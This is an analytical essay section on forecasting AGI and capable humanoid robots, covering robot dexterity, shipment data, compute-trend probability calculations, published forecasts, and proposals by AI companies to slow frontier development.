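In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them in a form people could still understand. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Video captures none of what these sensors detect, and remote operation captures little of it because operators usually get only crude feedback about force.

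Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

But the person did light the match, and robots without a sense of touch have turned keys and tied knots, although often slowly and unreliably. In the precision tasks that Rivière and Denain reviewed, robots typically took three to five times as long as people. The evidence that touch makes hands fast and dependable is stronger than the evidence that robots need touch to be dexterous.

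Brooks also points out that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him saying that machines that lift real loads can't shrink the way transistors do. Brooks thinks making them smaller might cut their price by a factor of four at most.

Brooks concludes from all this that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells computers to robot makers, had called capable humanoids a "few-years-away problem". Brooks also has a stake in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

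His date looks too late. The battery maker CATL already uses humanoids to plug in connectors on flexible cables, and claims 99% reliability. UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S, a factory humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000 (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Some customers buy robots to experiment with, so these robots may not be profitable yet, but they make a wait until after 2035 seem unlikely.

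### Demonstrations and paid work

Rivière and Denain's review shows how much reliability differs between demonstrations and paid work:

| Task | Robot or company | Setting | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handling warehouse items | Amazon's Vulcan, Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Paid work | Over 99% |
| Folding towels | DYNA Robotics | Paid work, over 200,000 towels | 99% |
| Sorting packages | Figure | One-hour demonstration | 95% |
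| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | Demonstration | 95% |
| Folding harder items, such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | Demonstration | 75% |
| Using a key and other household challenges | Physical Intelligence | Demonstration | 52% |

A robot that does a task 500 times a day needs help 25 times a day if it is 95% reliable, but only once every two days if it is 99.9% reliable. The paid jobs are also much narrower. Warehouses can arrange the work around the robot, and towels are all much alike. In homes, a robot has to cope with things it has never seen. Physical Intelligence has shown robots tidying and folding clothes in unfamiliar homes, but most demonstrations don't test whether a robot can handle unfamiliar things.

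A robot's speed matters less than it seems, because it can work long hours. A robot that takes three times as long as a person on each task but works 20 hours a day does almost as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

Price is not the main obstacle either. Unitree's G1 humanoid costs $13,500, 1X's Neo costs $20,000 and Figure's robot costs $130,000. If a robot lasts three years at 20 hours a day, the purchase price comes to less than $1 an hour for the Neo and about $6 for Figure's robot, before repairs and supervision. Many employers would pay that for a robot that could replace a worker, so better hands and software would matter more than a fourfold fall in price.

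Humanoid robot sales are growing very fast from a small base, but counts vary widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000 worldwide, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. Counterpoint Research, the source of the estimate of over 22,000, counted another 16,000 in the third quarter (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026).

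Few of these robots replace workers in factories. According to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨, over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and another 19% to guiding visitors and shoppers. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Most of those repeat fixed movements, and yearly installations had barely grown since 2021.

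### Would AGI speed robots up?

AGI requires only cognitive skill, so it could arrive before capable robots. It would almost certainly speed up their development, since it could design hands, build simulators, find the causes of failures and write control software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are pessimistic about AGI arriving by 2043, also expect it to speed up robotics. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra is early evidence of this, because the more capable general model was also a much better robot controller.

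Physical testing would still take time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company needs about three million hours of operation without an injury. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take five months to reach that total, and a major design change could mean starting the test again.

Manufacturing would take longer. Counterpoint's figures suggest that companies will ship about 55,000 humanoids in 2026. Shipments would have to grow a thousandfold to reach 55 million a year, which is close to the scale of the car industry. That takes ten years if shipments double every year, or five if they quadruple, as they did in the year to mid-2026. If shipments stayed near the 2026 level until robots were good enough for ordinary jobs and then doubled every year, robots would have to be that good by 2031 for shipments to reach 55 million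 a year by 2041. If shipments quadrupled every year instead, robots could be ready as late as 2036.

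## How likely do the trends make AGI by about 2041?

The trends make AGI more likely than not by 2041, though capable robots may take longer. A rough calculation gives about a 70% chance, with more than half of that falling before the end of 2030, while computing is still growing quickly. Published forecasts range from under 1% by 2043 to more than 50% by the end of 2027. Part of that spread comes from different definitions of AGI, and much of the rest from disagreement about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without much more hardware.

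### From a trend to a probability

To turn a growth rate into a probability of AGI, a forecaster also has to estimate how much more effective compute AGI needs. Nobody knows that amount, so the estimate has to be a range.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs more effective compute than any developer has at the end of 2026, and that the missing amount is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude. Then the chance of AGI by a given date is the share of those 12 orders that developers have covered by that date.

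Effective compute now grows about 15x a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the four years to the end of 2030 cover

4 × 1.18 = 4.7 orders, and 4.7 / 12 = 39%

Suppose growth then falls to 2x a year, close to what the middle path for computing implies. Effective compute would grow by only 3.3 orders of magnitude over the next eleven years, adding 28 percentage points and bringing the probability of AGI by the end of 2041 to 67%. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year would drop from about 10% to 2.5%, even though effective compute would still be growing exponentially. If growth had stayed at 15x a year, developers would have covered the whole range by early 2037.

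(Someone who reaches 2031 without AGI should give that year about 4%, not 2.5%, because 39% of the possibilities are gone.)

The width of the range matters a lot because, by the earlier comparison with biological anchors, 7 more orders of magnitude would roughly reach the anchor with a one-year horizon, and 12 would pass the evolution anchor. The last two columns also include a 30% chance that AGI needs something other than computing, such as a new way of learning, that nobody finds by 2041.

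| Orders of magnitude that may be missing | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2041 | By 2030, with the 30% | By 2041, with the 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 7 | 67% | 100% | 47% | 70% |
| Up to 12 | 39% | 67% | 27% | 47% |
| Up to 18 | 26% | 45% | 18% | 31% |

The 100% is a product of the sharp edge of the range, and nobody should be that sure. But the last two columns are too pessimistic, since researchers might well find the missing idea. Suppose they have a one-in-ten chance of finding it by 2030 and an even chance by 2041. Giving the 7-order and 12-order ranges equal weight, the estimates become

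0.7 × 53% + 0.3 × 10% = 40% by 2030

0.7 × 83% + 0.3 × 50% = 73% by 2041

This gives the figure of about 70%. The inputs are judgments, and other defensible judgments would give figures from about 45% to 90%.

The growth rates are uncertain too. If training compute grows only 2.5x a year until 2030, as fast as chip sales, instead of 5x, the chance of AGI by 2030 in the 12-order example falls from 39% to 29%. AI research done by AI could have a larger effect in the other direction. If it kept algorithms improving almost 6x a year on the middle path, as the model with AI researchers implied, developers would cover all 12 orders by mid-2038.

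### Forecasts that expect a feedback loop

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best team in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding as AGI. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

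METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest influence on these forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in pace gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

which is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched it and discarded the rest. In those that remained, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of these extends the productivity gains that researchers report, and another extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation.

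The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on the same few months of data from one company. METR's range for the total speed-up also extended as low as 1.3. When a model gives the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong. Discarding the simulations that don't fit corrects the model's settings but keeps its structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

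Forecasts of this kind have also moved a lot in both directions. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while his group was writing the scenario. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, Greenblatt's view shifted in the opposite direction from current opinion, and he concluded that AI would probably need a trend-breaking advance to automate AI research before 2028.

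Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

Patel mainly argues that AI research will change in the way mathematics has. In 2024, AI could barely solve high school competition problems. In 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, so a tireless search through combinations of known ideas is worth more to them. Patel says, for example, that researchers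 could have invented the Transformer about two years earlier from ideas they already had.

The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a proof conclusively with little computation, while testing a training method takes experiments, and some flaws show up only at large scale. In Epoch AI's test, where the goal was a measurable improvement in training, AI still achieved little of what people had. The podcaster Patel also accepts part of the skeptics' case. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and rejects the idea that GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

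Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a lower estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

### A slower forecast

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo trace their disagreement mainly to whether the software loop can run through many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil gives that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

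Erdil's comparatively slow forecast has a median of 2040, which means an even chance of full automation within fourteen years. AI could reach expert level at cognitive tasks before it automates everything, so someone can reject an imminent explosion and still think AGI by 2041 is more likely than not.

The two also made predictions that will be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

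### Surveys and forecasting markets

Large surveys of AI researchers give later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. Deployment takes time, but 69 years is a long time to keep employing people in jobs that machines do better. The two medians were also 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before, and changing only the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. These results suggest that many respondents don't have a stable estimate.

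Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI sooner, but their estimates fluctuate. They predict when someone will announce the first "general AI system", which must pass a specific set of tests.

- In February 2025 the median was April 2030, with half the probability between October 2026 and April 2038, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).
- By October 2025 it was June 2033, with a range of October 2028 to June 2045, on a question page by Anthony (2020).
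- By July 2026, Metaculus showed November 2030.

The median moved three years later in eight months, then most of the way back in the next nine. The range from October 2025, the latest of the three forecasts, still implies a very roughly 70% chance of AGI by 2041.

In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market that copies the question, showed an expected date of about 2036. This date is an average, so a few very late possibilities can make it much later than the median. The tests for general AI include a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to identify the machine, and Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus's criteria can also involve robotics. AI could therefore reach expert level at cognitive work without passing.

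| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date or probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes a set of tests | median November 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
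| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | median 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labor | median 2116 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Cheap AGI and robots, in use at scale | 0.4% by 2043 |

### The case for less than 1%

The last row comes from the most carefully argued low estimate, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders submitted to a contest. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that the AI must be in wide use by 2043, and call it "transformative AGI". They list ten things that have to happen and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

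| Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Developers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't delay it | 90% |
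| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.4%

AGI in the sense of expert-level cognitive ability doesn't require three of these conditions: low running costs, robots and mass production. Without them, the remaining estimates multiply to 9%. The five possible derailments also matter less for AGI than for transformative AGI, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation and war to become more likely once AGI exists. Leaving out the derailments too gives 60% × 40%, or 24%. So even the most pessimistic serious forecast implies a probability between 9% and 24% for AGI itself, rather than below 1%.

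**Correlation between the steps.** Multiplying ten probabilities is valid, provided each one really takes the earlier successes into account. That is hard to do by intuition. In another invented example, AI progress is either easy or hard, with equal chances. Ten steps each succeed 80% of the time if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.1%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is

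½ × 0.8¹⁰ + ½ × 0.2¹⁰ = 5.4%

or 55 times as much. After a few successes, we would be almost certain that progress is easy and should expect the next step to succeed about 80% of the time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say they assumed far more chip factories and far cheaper chips than they would otherwise expect, and raised the risks of war and regulation because AGI would make them worse. But their adjustment for running costs looks too small. If developers have already invented AGI and trained it quickly, it probably doesn't need an enormous amount of computing, because otherwise they couldn't have afforded the experiments. Success at the first two steps should therefore make AGI much more likely to be cheap to run.

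**The 16% for running costs** rests on their estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that AGI has an 80% chance of needing within four orders of magnitude of that, more or fewer. They put the hardware of 2023 about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost and expect it to improve by at most two. AGI would therefore have to need about three orders of magnitude fewer operations than the brain. If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an 80% range of ±4 means a standard deviation of 3.1, and the chance of being at least 3 below the middle is about 17%, close to their 16%.

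The result depends almost entirely on where the middle of the curve is. Moving it to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, with everything else the same, would make the chance about 80% and raise the final answer from 0.4% to 2%.

Evidence since 2023 favors the lower center. The AI agents that tried to write conference papers in 2026 could spend about $21 an hour running the model and used less than half of that, so cost doesn't explain why their research was poor. AI has also learned to do tasks that take people a week, so 60% and 40% look low for the first two conditions.

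If each of the first three conditions now has an 80% chance, the full product becomes 5%. It is still low because it also includes the conditions for robots and factories and the chance of avoiding derailments. AGI alone needs only the first two conditions, which gives it a 64% chance, or 24% if the risks of all five derailments are included in full. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are therefore much more convincing about how long it would take to transform the whole economy than about when AGI will exist.

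### Why an able AI may change little at first

That difference between ability and effect is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they argue that the pace of social change depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. An earlier essay in the same tradition, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

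Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If, hypothetically, a drug took three years to discover and seven to test, instant discovery would only cut the total from ten years to seven. They want research into whether simulations and better regulation could shorten trials, and AI could presumably help with that too.

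This argument bears only indirectly on the date of AGI. AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. But slow adoption elsewhere would reduce AI companies' revenue, leaving them less money for chips and slowing the growth of computing during the 2030s.

Their other claim is a stronger argument against early dates for AGI. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks, and AGI would have to do both well. If the gap persists, the benchmarks that forecasters extrapolate will keep making AGI look closer than it is.

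### How past forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

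| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
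| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were too slow for two reasons. AI began improving faster in 2024, but Todd often put a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. An advance that takes a score from 2% to 4% is likely to take it from 10% to 20% later, rather than to 12%.

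Most of these results are for tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI is strongest. In the wider economy, though, most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, found that four of the five high-profile predictions it had settled were wrong. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had not made radiologists obsolete, written 90% of code or become smarter than any human by the dates given, and the site judged that AI agents had not joined the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

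Forecasters should probably move their estimates of AI's abilities somewhat earlier because of this record, but not their estimates of its effects. Even the correction for abilities should be limited, because spending on computing was growing extremely fast during these 18 months. People who learned from that period to trust the steep trend could make the opposite mistake when it slows.

### Deliberate slowing

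Many of the early forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they can. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He announced the first concrete steps in November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

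Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

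The six-week delay makes very little difference to when dangerous abilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modeled it as postponing them by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the later training run can use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

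A waiting period before using new models for research weakens the feedback loop itself. Anthropic will try this for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that hopelessly inadequate. Over six more generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

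| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Amodei proposes an initial legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

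Delays of weeks or months hardly change the odds for 2041. A long international pause would change them more. In the 12-order example, a five-year pause that shifted the whole trend later would lower the chance of AGI by the end of 2041 from 67% to 54%. The effect is this small because the five years lost come from the end of the period, when growth is slow. A pause would have to start soon and last more than seven years to make AGI by 2041 unlikely in that example.
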